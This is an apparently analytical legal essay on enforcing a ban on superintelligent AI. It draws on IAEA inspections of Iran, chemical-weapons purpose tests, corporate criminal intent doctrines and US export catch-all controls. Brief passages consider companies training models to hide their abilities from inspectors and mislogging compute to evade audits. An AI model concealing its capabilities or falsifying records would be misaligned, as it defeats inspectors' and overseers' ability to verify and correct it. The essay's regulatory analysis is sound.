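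According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the agency doesn't have to determine what a country did with diverted material, or whether it went into a weapon. The article defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a first bomb might take. If 25 kg has gone missing, the government can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody has proved it wanted a bomb. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can also act if it finds that inspectors can't verify that no diversion has taken place.

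Inspectors look for missing material with simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

The amount of nuclear material inspectors measure rarely matches the declared amount exactly, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to pipes. In August 2011 inspectors measured the uranium metal and waste from old experiments at a Tehran laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. In 2014 the IAEA decided that the gap was within the uncertainty of its methods. In 2022 another mismatch appeared in material from the same laboratory. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 and withdrew the correction that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

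The missing 19.8 kg was natural uranium, so it contained only about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. It mattered because weapons designers need uranium metal, which few other people in Iran needed. Inspectors found the discrepancy by counting the material, but they could not explain it from the count alone.

The rule is also somewhat uncertain. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) points out that "diversion" is not a term of art, and that differences in wording between IAEA documents have led to debate about what counts as non-compliance.

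### What the IAEA found in Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran had been building nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA, and the IAEA's Board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. Inspectors then spent years investigating what they called the possible military dimensions of its nuclear programme. In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) published an annex of its evidence in twelve areas. Much of it came from more than a thousand pages of reports, drawings and videos that a member state had supplied. The agency also used information from more than ten other governments, satellite images and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.

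The annex separated activities with civilian uses from those specific to nuclear weapons. High-speed cameras, neutron sources and radiation detectors have civilian uses, as do exploding-bridgewire detonators, which fire very fast and almost simultaneously. But two governments said that Iran had also used computers to model how explosives would compress a sphere of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA couldn't see what use that had apart from a nuclear explosive.

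Documents also described engineers fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile. The IAEA and outside experts compared a nuclear warhead with other possibilities, such as chemical weapons, conventional explosives and a satellite. They concluded that only a nuclear warhead was consistent with a payload designed to explode in the air. At a meeting in May 2008, Iran agreed that the work would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if the information were true, but said that the documents were forgeries. The IAEA thought they were too long, complex and consistent to be forgeries. An AI company whose leaked roadmap ended in superintelligence might also claim that the document was forged, and the argument would then be about who wrote the roadmap instead of what it meant.

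Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reassessed all twelve areas. The table lists the main ones.

| Activity | Innocent explanation | Conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling a nuclear explosive on computers | Iran denied doing it; some related modelling also applies to conventional explosives | Iran did it before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete and fragmented |
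| Fitting a spherical payload to a missile | Iran said the documents were forged | Two workshops named in the documents exist; nothing else new |
| Exploding-bridgewire detonators | Safer handling of conventional explosives; oil and gas wells | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, but with growing civilian and conventional military use |
| Setting off explosives at many points at once | Improving conventional munitions | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, with a small number of other uses |
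| A large explosives chamber at the Parchin military site | Iran said the building stored chemicals | The evidence doesn't support Iran's account; the chamber wasn't there in 2015 |
| Instructions for making uranium metal hemispheres | Iran said it never asked for them | No sign that Iran acted on them |

The IAEA was most confident about the purpose of Iran's work where it relied most on documents and computer files, some of which Iran disputed. Iran admitted making the detonators and showed inspectors a video, but the detonators also had innocent uses. An AI investigator would probably have the same problem. She could easily establish that a data centre exists, but she would learn much more about its purpose from a memo whose meaning or authorship the company disputes.

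Inspectors sometimes learned as much from Iran's explanations as from its equipment. Iran told the IAEA that it had needed safer detonators because of explosives accidents. It listed five, but they had happened at the wrong time and were unrelated to the detonator programme. It later listed six more, at least one of which didn't seem to involve a detonator. After inspectors asked to visit a building at Parchin, satellite images showed workers covering it, demolishing others nearby and scraping the ground. Iran said the building had been used to store chemicals, but samples from inside contained none of the explosive compounds that would have supported this.

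The IAEA concluded only that the work at Parchin had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what happened there, whereas an American judge might have told a jury to presume that any lost evidence was unfavorable to Iran.

The IAEA's overall assessment was that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. Some activities continued later, but they never went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The IAEA found no credible signs of them after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them. It never wrote that Iran had meant to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies were much blunter in 2007, when they said that Iranian military bodies had been working to develop nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003.

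The difference may reflect the IAEA's limited mandate, but diplomacy probably mattered too. Iran had agreed that July to a deal that would lift sanctions, and the Board closed the matter 13 days after the report. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* complained that for most of the twelve issues the IAEA had simply repeated its 2011 evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it contained a plan to build five warheads. If the archive is genuine, as many experts outside Iran believe, it proved more about Iran's aim than years of inspection had.

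### The finding of June 2025 and its aftermath

The Board's next finding of non-compliance didn't depend on Iran's aim. From 2019 the IAEA reported particles of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran explained the particles at one site to the agency's satisfaction and suggested that sabotage might account for the rest. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had repeatedly given no answers or answers that weren't technically credible. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that this failure to cooperate put Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and it demanded credible explanations and the current location of the material.

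By then Iran also had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if enriched further. Iran had said that it wanted the uranium to make medical isotopes, but no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* reports that American intelligence agencies had for years believed that Iran stopped its weapons programme in late 2003. The stockpile doesn't rule that out, because a government can gather what it needs for a bomb and put off deciding whether to build one. Under Foster's criteria, such a government might not be violating Article II. Similarly, an AI company might not be violating a ban based on purpose if it gathered what it needed for superintelligence but put off deciding whether to build it.

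Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined in on 21 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. A September agreement to resume inspections collapsed in November, after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspectors have done almost no work in the country. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", its term for an unbroken record of what material exists and where.

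The Board delayed reporting its 2025 finding to the Security Council because members wanted to give Iran time to choose a different path, according to a UK government statement (2026). It made the report on 9 September 2026, its first about Iran in 20 years according to Murphy (2026) of Reuters. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Iran rejected its legal basis (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). The Associated Press (2026) noted that inspections were impossible during the war anyway. China and Russia opposed the decision, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

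The rule on unexplained material therefore worked as its drafters intended, since it let the IAEA make a finding without proving intent. But the IAEA couldn't make anyone respond sensibly to that finding. A national AI regulator would have an easier time because it can ask a court to shut down a data centre, but a body enforcing an international ban on superintelligence would have the same problem as the IAEA.

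### The general purpose criterion

Counting material, as the IAEA does, doesn't work for chemical and biological weapons, because bacteria multiply and industry uses poisonous chemicals by the tonne. The treaties instead define these weapons by their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars members from developing or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Congress borrowed the biological convention's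 wording for the American possession offence described earlier.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Water companies buy it to kill germs, and their cylinders are not considered weapons. International investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in 2018. That cylinder was a chemical weapon, although chlorine is on none of the convention's lists of controlled substances.

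The quantity of a dual-use material can reveal a weapons programme. Iraq told UN inspectors that the nearly 40 tonnes of bacterial growth nutrients it imported in 1988 were for testing hospital patients. Its hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and the nutrients had arrived in large drums instead of the small packs that hospital laboratories normally buy. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors could argue from quantity because they knew roughly how much a hospital uses, and there is no such figure for an AI company.

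The criterion is of little use without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, as well as lists, called schedules, of chemicals that have been used as weapons or could help make them. For most listed chemicals, the schedules determine which factories must make declarations and receive inspectors, but whether anyone has broken the law depends on what the chemical is for. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a listed chemical used to make both ink and mustard gas.

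Under S. 5493, a system that displays any one of six precursor characteristics is itself unlawful. A drafter could instead treat these characteristics like the chemical schedules. A model that could automate AI research would then trigger an inspection of the company, which would be breaking the law only if its work had no adequate peaceful justification. This would answer Schlangen's complaint that the bill outlaws products already on sale. It would also require someone to judge the company's purposes, which the list was meant to avoid, though inspectors' reports would provide evidence.

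A general criterion would also cover a route to superintelligence that the drafters hadn't thought of. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in 2018 was a Novichok, a type that wasn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules until 2020. Using it was already illegal because nobody could claim a peaceful purpose for it.

### Whether AI development has a step with no civilian use

Nuclear inspectors can rely on a few activities that are very hard to explain innocently, such as machining uranium metal into hemispheres. If AI development had a step like that, a ban could prohibit it with much less need to prove intent.

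There may be no activity in AI development that could only be explained by an intent to build superintelligence. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, so the work on them has to diverge at some point, but superintelligence would be a more capable version of what AI companies already sell. Even a company that let AI systems run its research alone could say it was doing so to save on salaries, the reason most companies automate work.

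Someone who thinks there is a step toward superintelligence that commercial work wouldn't explain would probably point to removing people from the research. Customers pay for a good model and don't care whether anyone approved its design. If a company's AI systems already do most of the research, removing the last human approvals may add little to the next product while letting each generation build its successor much faster. Training a model to hide its abilities from inspectors is another candidate, since no honest customer wants that.

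Removing human approvals and training a model to hide its abilities are both less clear evidence of intent than a uranium hemisphere. A company in a race would gain commercially from removing approvals that slowed it down by even a few weeks, and keeping them proves little, because a manager can approve everything without reading it. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive so they can learn to catch deception. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows small amounts of nerve agent for protective research, and a ban could similarly allow deceptive models below a certain size. Hiding abilities is also stronger evidence of evasion than of an attempt to build superintelligence, because a company might hide the abilities of an ordinary model that had broken the limit on computing power.

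I think those who say there is no such step are right for now, and that removing human approvals comes closest. It could become a better test if AI systems did nearly all the research, because whether people were involved would then be one of the few differences left between companies.

The nuclear regime's rule on "purposes unknown" may be the more useful one to borrow. Computing power can be counted, and a ban could make it an offence to use a large amount without being able to explain its purpose. An inspector would multiply a company's chips by the hours they ran and subtract the chip-hours used by the jobs in its logs, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The rule would depend on developers' declarations, but a prosecutor would not have to prove what the unexplained work was meant to achieve.

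Accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its accounts were off by 4%, about 2.9 million chip-hours would be missing. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is just over 10^25 operations, enough for a training run at the limit in S. 5493. The IAEA accepted a gap of about 7% at the Tehran laboratory.

A company could also log a training run as serving customers, and an inspector who arrived later would have no physical trace to check. The uranium particles that led to the finding against Iran came from work that the IAEA thought had mostly ended by the early 2000s, and inspectors could still collect them more than 15 years later. Chips look the same after a calculation, whatever they calculated. The records would therefore have to be made while the chips were running and kept where the company couldn't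 edit them.

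## Whose intent counts: the company or its people

Even complete records of a company's computing show only what its chips did. If an offence requires a purpose, a prosecutor charging the company must also prove that the company had it. Legal systems differ on whose intent counts as the company's.

Consider an invented company. Its chief executive tells conferences that it will build superintelligence, and he means it, but he leaves the research to others. Its board has approved only commercial products. A research team is working on recursive self-improvement because its leader wants cheaper research, and neither the chief executive nor the board knows much about the work. The law forbids developing AI for the purpose of reaching superintelligence. (If it forbade recursive self-improvement itself, the team's own aim would be enough in an American federal court.)

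### American law and the lowest employee

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad's assistant traffic manager had illegally refunded part of the freight charges on sugar shipments. The railroad argued that convicting it would punish its innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company acts only through its agents, so the law can treat their purposes as the company's. Federal courts now generally hold a company liable if any employee, however junior, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

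Instructions to employees not to break the law don't necessarily protect a company from conviction. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that hadn't paid towards a campaign to attract conventions. His managers said they had told him not to take part in the boycott, but an appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction.

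The board therefore can't protect our company just by approving only commercial products. If one engineer on the team were trying to bring about superintelligence, partly for the company's sake, the law would attribute that purpose to the company. This is a harsh rule for an employer with thousands of staff, some of whom probably joined because they want superintelligence. The Justice Department's guidelines soften the rule by advising prosecutors that charging a company that has a strong compliance programme may be inappropriate when one rogue employee acted alone.

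In the example, though, nobody on the team wants superintelligence. The chief executive wants it but isn't doing the research. If he had known about the team and encouraged it, he could be guilty himself, and so could the company. Otherwise the prosecutor has to combine his aim with the team's work.

### Adding minds together

Courts sometimes add up what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. According to LexPlug's case summary, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew large sums on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. He used several cheques each time, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't file reports.

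The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, because companies divide up their work and could otherwise escape liability by keeping each employee ignorant. Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the court held that "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties could prove this.

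Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' intentions than their knowledge. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial judge wrote that employees' specific intent can't be aggregated the way their knowledge can. Some judges doubt that even knowledge can be combined when the law requires a guilty state of mind. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while having conflicts of interest. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew, so jurors could have found the company liable without finding that any one employee knew its claims for payment were false.

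This matters when choosing which mental state the ban should require. If one engineer knows how much computing power a model used and another knows its scores on tests of AI research, a court could well find that the company knew it had crossed a legal limit. But the court would probably not combine the chief executive's ambition with the team's unrelated reasons to find that the company's purpose was to build superintelligence. If the ban requires purpose, the company in our example should therefore be acquitted.

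Splitting a superintelligence project into pieces that look innocent to the people working on them shouldn't protect a company, because whoever split it up would know what the pieces were for, and that person's intent would count as the company's. The harder case is a company that drifts towards superintelligence without anyone planning it.

### Senior people only

The Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict a company of a serious crime. Under section 2.07, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorised, requested, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else with enough responsibility that his conduct can fairly be taken as company policy. A lone engineer's intent to build superintelligence wouldn't be enough to convict the company. But if he acted on it and the chief executive recklessly tolerated it,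 the company would be guilty even if the board hadn't approved. Federal courts don't use this test, so it would matter mainly if a state passed its own ban.

English law used to be narrower still. Under the identification doctrine, a company had a criminal intention only if its "directing mind and will" did, which usually meant its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager wasn't Tesco's directing mind. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatar in 2008. The judge held that the chief executive and finance director hadn't been the bank's directing mind for those deals, because the board had kept the final say. Our company could have made the same argument, since its board never approved superintelligence.

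Parliament has since replaced the doctrine in practice. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies liable for economic crimes that senior managers commit within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that section 250 of that Act applies the same test to every criminal offence. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, section 250 came into force on 29 June 2026, so it would cover offences under a British superintelligence ban without further drafting.

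What a manager does matters more than his title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the definition is likely to capture people who play a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of a company's activities are run, or who actually manage those activities. The chief executive qualifies. The leader of a research team probably does too if research is a large part of the business, even if she has few staff.

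CMS expects plenty of argument about contested cases. Companies also have less protection than under the American rule in one respect, because a company can be liable even if it is the victim of its manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A research chief who secretly used his employer's chips for his own superintelligence project could therefore make the employer guilty, and good compliance procedures would be no defence. Moving the work overseas might not help either, because Osborne Clarke says companies can still be liable for some conduct that happens entirely abroad.

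But the new test still requires a senior manager to commit the offence. In the example, the research leader lacks the forbidden aim and the chief executive isn't involved in the research, so the company isn't liable under this test either.

### Australia's corporate culture test

Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995 comes closest to judging the company as a whole. It attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove the authorisation or permission through the board or a high managerial agent, as under the Model Penal Code. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, either across the company or in the part where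 the offence took place.

A prosecutor could use the chief executive's speeches here, even though he knew little about the team. The argument would be that researchers who heard the speeches, and saw colleagues promoted for automating research, understood what the company wanted. The company would reply that its board had signalled otherwise by approving only commercial products. The Act allows a court to consider whether the employee reasonably believed that a senior manager would have approved the offence, and a researcher at this company might well have believed that.

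The test is attractive for a ban on superintelligence, but prosecutors have hardly used it. It might also catch a company for its enthusiasm. An ambitious slogan shows that a company is ambitious, but the prosecutor would still have to connect that ambition to the breach.

### Executives who didn't know

American law can also punish executives who had no part in an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), government inspectors found rats in the warehouses of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, who asked his staff to deal with the problem and was told they were doing so. When the inspectors returned, they found more signs of rodents. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so. Executives have a defence only if they were powerless to prevent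 the violation.

Park paid a $250 fine, but later defendants have received harsher penalties. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack DeCoster, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors hadn't shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

A rule like *Park*'s would make our chief executive and probably some directors guilty if the team broke the ban, since they could have stopped it. Under S. 5493, decision-makers would be guilty only if they acted at least recklessly, which means they must have been aware of the risk. A director who had never heard of the team should be acquitted. The chief executive would find it harder to claim ignorance, because someone who promises superintelligence and funds researchers without asking what they do may well suspect where their work is heading.

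The bill's approach is fairer than applying *Park* would be, because sentences can reach 20 years. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil* (1991), a hazardous waste case, the First Circuit held that an executive's position couldn't replace proof of knowledge where the statute required it. Courts would probably apply the same rule to recklessness.

Deciding who counts as a decision-maker is harder. A finance director has a more senior title than the researcher who chooses what the next model will learn, but the researcher may have more influence over what the company builds. The British definition, which is based on influence, would handle this better than a list of job titles. It would also discourage companies from leaving dangerous choices to people too junior to face prison.

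### Junior researchers and open opponents

Under ordinary American law, a junior researcher who helps commit a crime is guilty of it only if she means to help and knows what she is helping with. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal involving a gun, that an accomplice must know about the gun early enough to walk away. An engineer who cleans data for a model without being told its purpose should therefore not be guilty of the crime.

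S. 5493 would ban junior staff from the industry for ten years, according to HK01. That ban may be easier to impose than a criminal sentence. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court treated an order barring bankers from their industry as a civil penalty. So Congress could probably let the new department ban an engineer if it finds that she more likely than not broke the law. Ten years out of AI might end a 25-year-old researcher's career. A fair law would require proof that the employee knew what the project was, and would exempt anyone who reported it promptly.

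Some AI company employees openly oppose building superintelligence. In the Los Angeles Times report, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path and said a ban would be a positive change. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

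An employee who held such views would have a good defence to a charge of purposeful development, provided that his own work wasn't aimed at superintelligence. The defence is weaker if he deliberately built it while wishing the company would stop, since a person can act reluctantly and still act on purpose. Where recklessness is enough for a conviction, his statements would show that he saw the risk. American courts usually expect a person leaving a conspiracy to do something that plainly ends his part in it, such as telling the other members that he is out or going to the authorities, so it isn't enough to complain and carry on.

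Opposition to a project inside a company doesn't cancel the purpose of colleagues who support it. Like a rejected safety draft, that opposition can also show that the company knew of the risk.

### Whether a company has intentions of its own

Under all the rules above except, arguably, Australia's, a court looks for a guilty person and then blames the company. Some philosophers think a company can have an aim that few or none of its people share. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011), partly by showing what can happen when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose three directors vote on two policies that together amount to a plan to build superintelligence.

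| Director | Let AI design its successors? | Continue until it surpasses people in most domains? | Wants both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each policy passes, so the company has adopted a plan that two of its three directors don't want. List and Pettit argue that a group which acts consistently on such decisions has attitudes that can't be inferred from its members' attitudes one by one, and that it can be responsible for what it does. If director A resigned the next day, the plan would go ahead with no one left on the board who had wanted it.

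Critics think this misdescribes what people do. Manuel Velasquez argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a company's members carry out its acts and so bear the responsibility, and that blaming the company can let them escape it. In the example, B and C know what the company will do and can still vote to stop it, so a law requiring knowledge or recklessness might reach them without a theory of corporate minds. The dispute matters most if the ban requires proof of purpose, because each of them can truthfully deny wanting the result.

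The law professor Mihailis Diamantis offers a practical alternative in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016). Jurors would infer a company's mental state from its conduct and circumstances, much as they do with a person, without first finding a guilty employee. At our company, they would consider the speeches, the board papers and the team's research together to decide what the company was trying to do. This would deal with drift, but jurors might attribute a single aim to a company that was actually divided or just badly coordinated.

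In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as intending the decisions their automated systems reach, because otherwise they will escape liability as software replaces staff. AI developers are close to raising this problem. If AI agents chose the research direction that led to superintelligence, there would be no employee's purpose to attribute to the company under *New York Central*. Prosecutors would have to ask what the people who started the agents knew, and recklessness would again be easier to prove than intent.

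### Dissolving the company

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the sponsors' "corporate death penalty" means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. States normally charter American companies, which may be why the bill has AI companies hold federal charters that the federal government could cancel.

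Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm in the Enron shredding case, shows the harm that convicting a company can do. A jury convicted it in June 2002. It gave up auditing public companies that August, and most of its roughly 28,000 American staff lost their jobs or left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

During deliberations, the Andersen jurors asked whether they all had to agree on which employee had acted corruptly. The judge told them they didn't. Under that answer, a jury could convict a company even if jurors disagreed about who had the criminal intent. The Andersen jurors reportedly did agree in the end, on an in-house lawyer who had suggested changes to a memo.

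Under the federal sentencing guidelines, if a company operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the judge should set a fine large enough to take all its net assets. Our company probably wouldn't meet that test, because it mostly sells lawful products. A company that had superintelligence as its only goal and kept working on it after a ban might.

A superintelligence ban could reserve dissolution for similar cases. Jurors would have to agree, beyond reasonable doubt, that the same director or senior manager purposely or knowingly pursued the banned system. They would also have to find that the project was central to the company's business or continued after an official warning. Lesser violations could lead to fines, or to forfeiture of the model and the chips used to train it.

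A court can stop a project, and the government can seize a model, without dissolving the company. The case for acting quickly on weaker evidence is much stronger for these measures than for dissolution, even if supporters of the bill might consider a company that recklessly came close to building superintelligence too dangerous to survive. Researchers would also keep their knowledge after a dissolution. Many of Andersen's partners moved to rival accounting firms, and the staff of a dissolved AI company could also move to rivals unless the government proved enough against each of them to bar them from the industry.

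## Controls that turn on what suppliers and customers know

A company that trains very large AI models usually gets its chips, electricity and money from other companies. A ban could put duties on those suppliers, depending on what they know about the developer's plans. Export law has worked this way since the early 1990s, when the United States tightened its rules partly because Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods for its weapons programmes.

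Most export controls use lists. A seller looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. A catch-all control also covers unlisted products if the seller knows that the buyer will put them to a forbidden use.

### A catch-all control step by step

The American catch-all controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. One of the simplest is section 744.4, *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. Suppose an American company wants to sell an ordinary industrial pump to a factory abroad.

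1. The control covers any item subject to the regulations, which includes nearly everything made in the United States. The pump doesn't have to be on a list.
2. The forbidden end use is work on chemical or biological weapons, from design to stockpiling and repair, in any country. Making fertiliser with the pump is fine.
3. The seller must know, when it ships the pump, that the factory will use it for that work.
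4. If the seller knows this, it needs a licence, and none of the usual exceptions apply. BIS considers what the pump would contribute and what assurances the buyer has given. It refuses the licence if the sale would make a material contribution to the weapons.

The seller's own aim doesn't matter, so a company that only wants to sell pumps still breaks the law if it knows about the weapons and ships without a licence.

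### What counts as knowledge

BIS applies the definition of knowledge in section 772.1 to nearly all of the regulations. Under that definition, a seller knows something if it is sure of it or aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others. The definition covers future events, which wilful blindness in criminal law does not, so it would suit cases against suppliers to an unfinished AI project.

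BIS also publishes guidance for exporters on handling suspicious orders, which lists 29 red flags. Some are simple, such as a customer who pays cash for very expensive equipment, declines routine installation or won't say what the product is for. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers.

A seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. If it sees one, it must ask questions. It may go ahead if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or apply for a licence. BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing salespeople to keep customers from mentioning the end use. As in federal criminal cases, one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

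### Letters that tell the exporter

BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence, usually in an "is informed" letter. The company then needs one even if it disagrees with BIS about the customer. Under section 744.4, BIS need only find an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer will use the item for weapons or pass it on to someone who will. An official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. A company that has received no letter must still act on what it knows.

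The government has used these letters to restrict AI chips quickly. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China needed a licence, and BIS published general rules that October. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so until BIS publishes a rule, a competitor may be free to make the same sale.

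### The European version

Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 covers unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to some military uses. It separates three situations that overlap in American law.

| Exporter's position | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities have informed it of the forbidden use | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| It is aware of the forbidden use | Must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence | Needs a licence |
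| It has grounds for suspicion | Needs a licence only if its member state has passed a law requiring one | Must ask questions, and risks having "knowledge" if it goes ahead without a good answer |

Under Britain's version, an exporter who suspects that goods might go into weapons of mass destruction needs a licence, unless they have made all reasonable enquiries and are satisfied that the goods won't.

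The EU rule in the middle row would suit AI better than the American one. A cloud provider that learned something alarming would only have to report it to officials, who could demand the customer's documents and would judge what it meant.

### AI chips and model training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) explains how the catch-all controls apply to AI. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre that starts using chips it already has for such training may also need a licence, as may Americans who help with the training. Exporters therefore had to consider how a model might be used before it was trained.

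The statement made it harder for exporters to plead ignorance, though it wasn't a regulation. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), guidance like this itself gives exporters "knowledge". Two months later Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) points out that the BIS part of the settlement relied not just on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable.

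Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS closed this gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

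Under the new section 744.24, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 750 of them would take about five months to perform the 10^25 operations at which S. 5493's pause begins.

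Several features of the rule would be useful in a ban on superintelligence. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, even if the person who now has the chips took no part in the original sale (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Suppliers must warn recipients about this, so recipients can't easily claim ignorance later. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats a data centre's refusal to provide enough information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the law then presumes that the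 supplier knows of a forbidden use.

The rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS power over computing services. BIS claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that position at length. A ban should say explicitly that it covers computing time, so that suppliers know this from the start.

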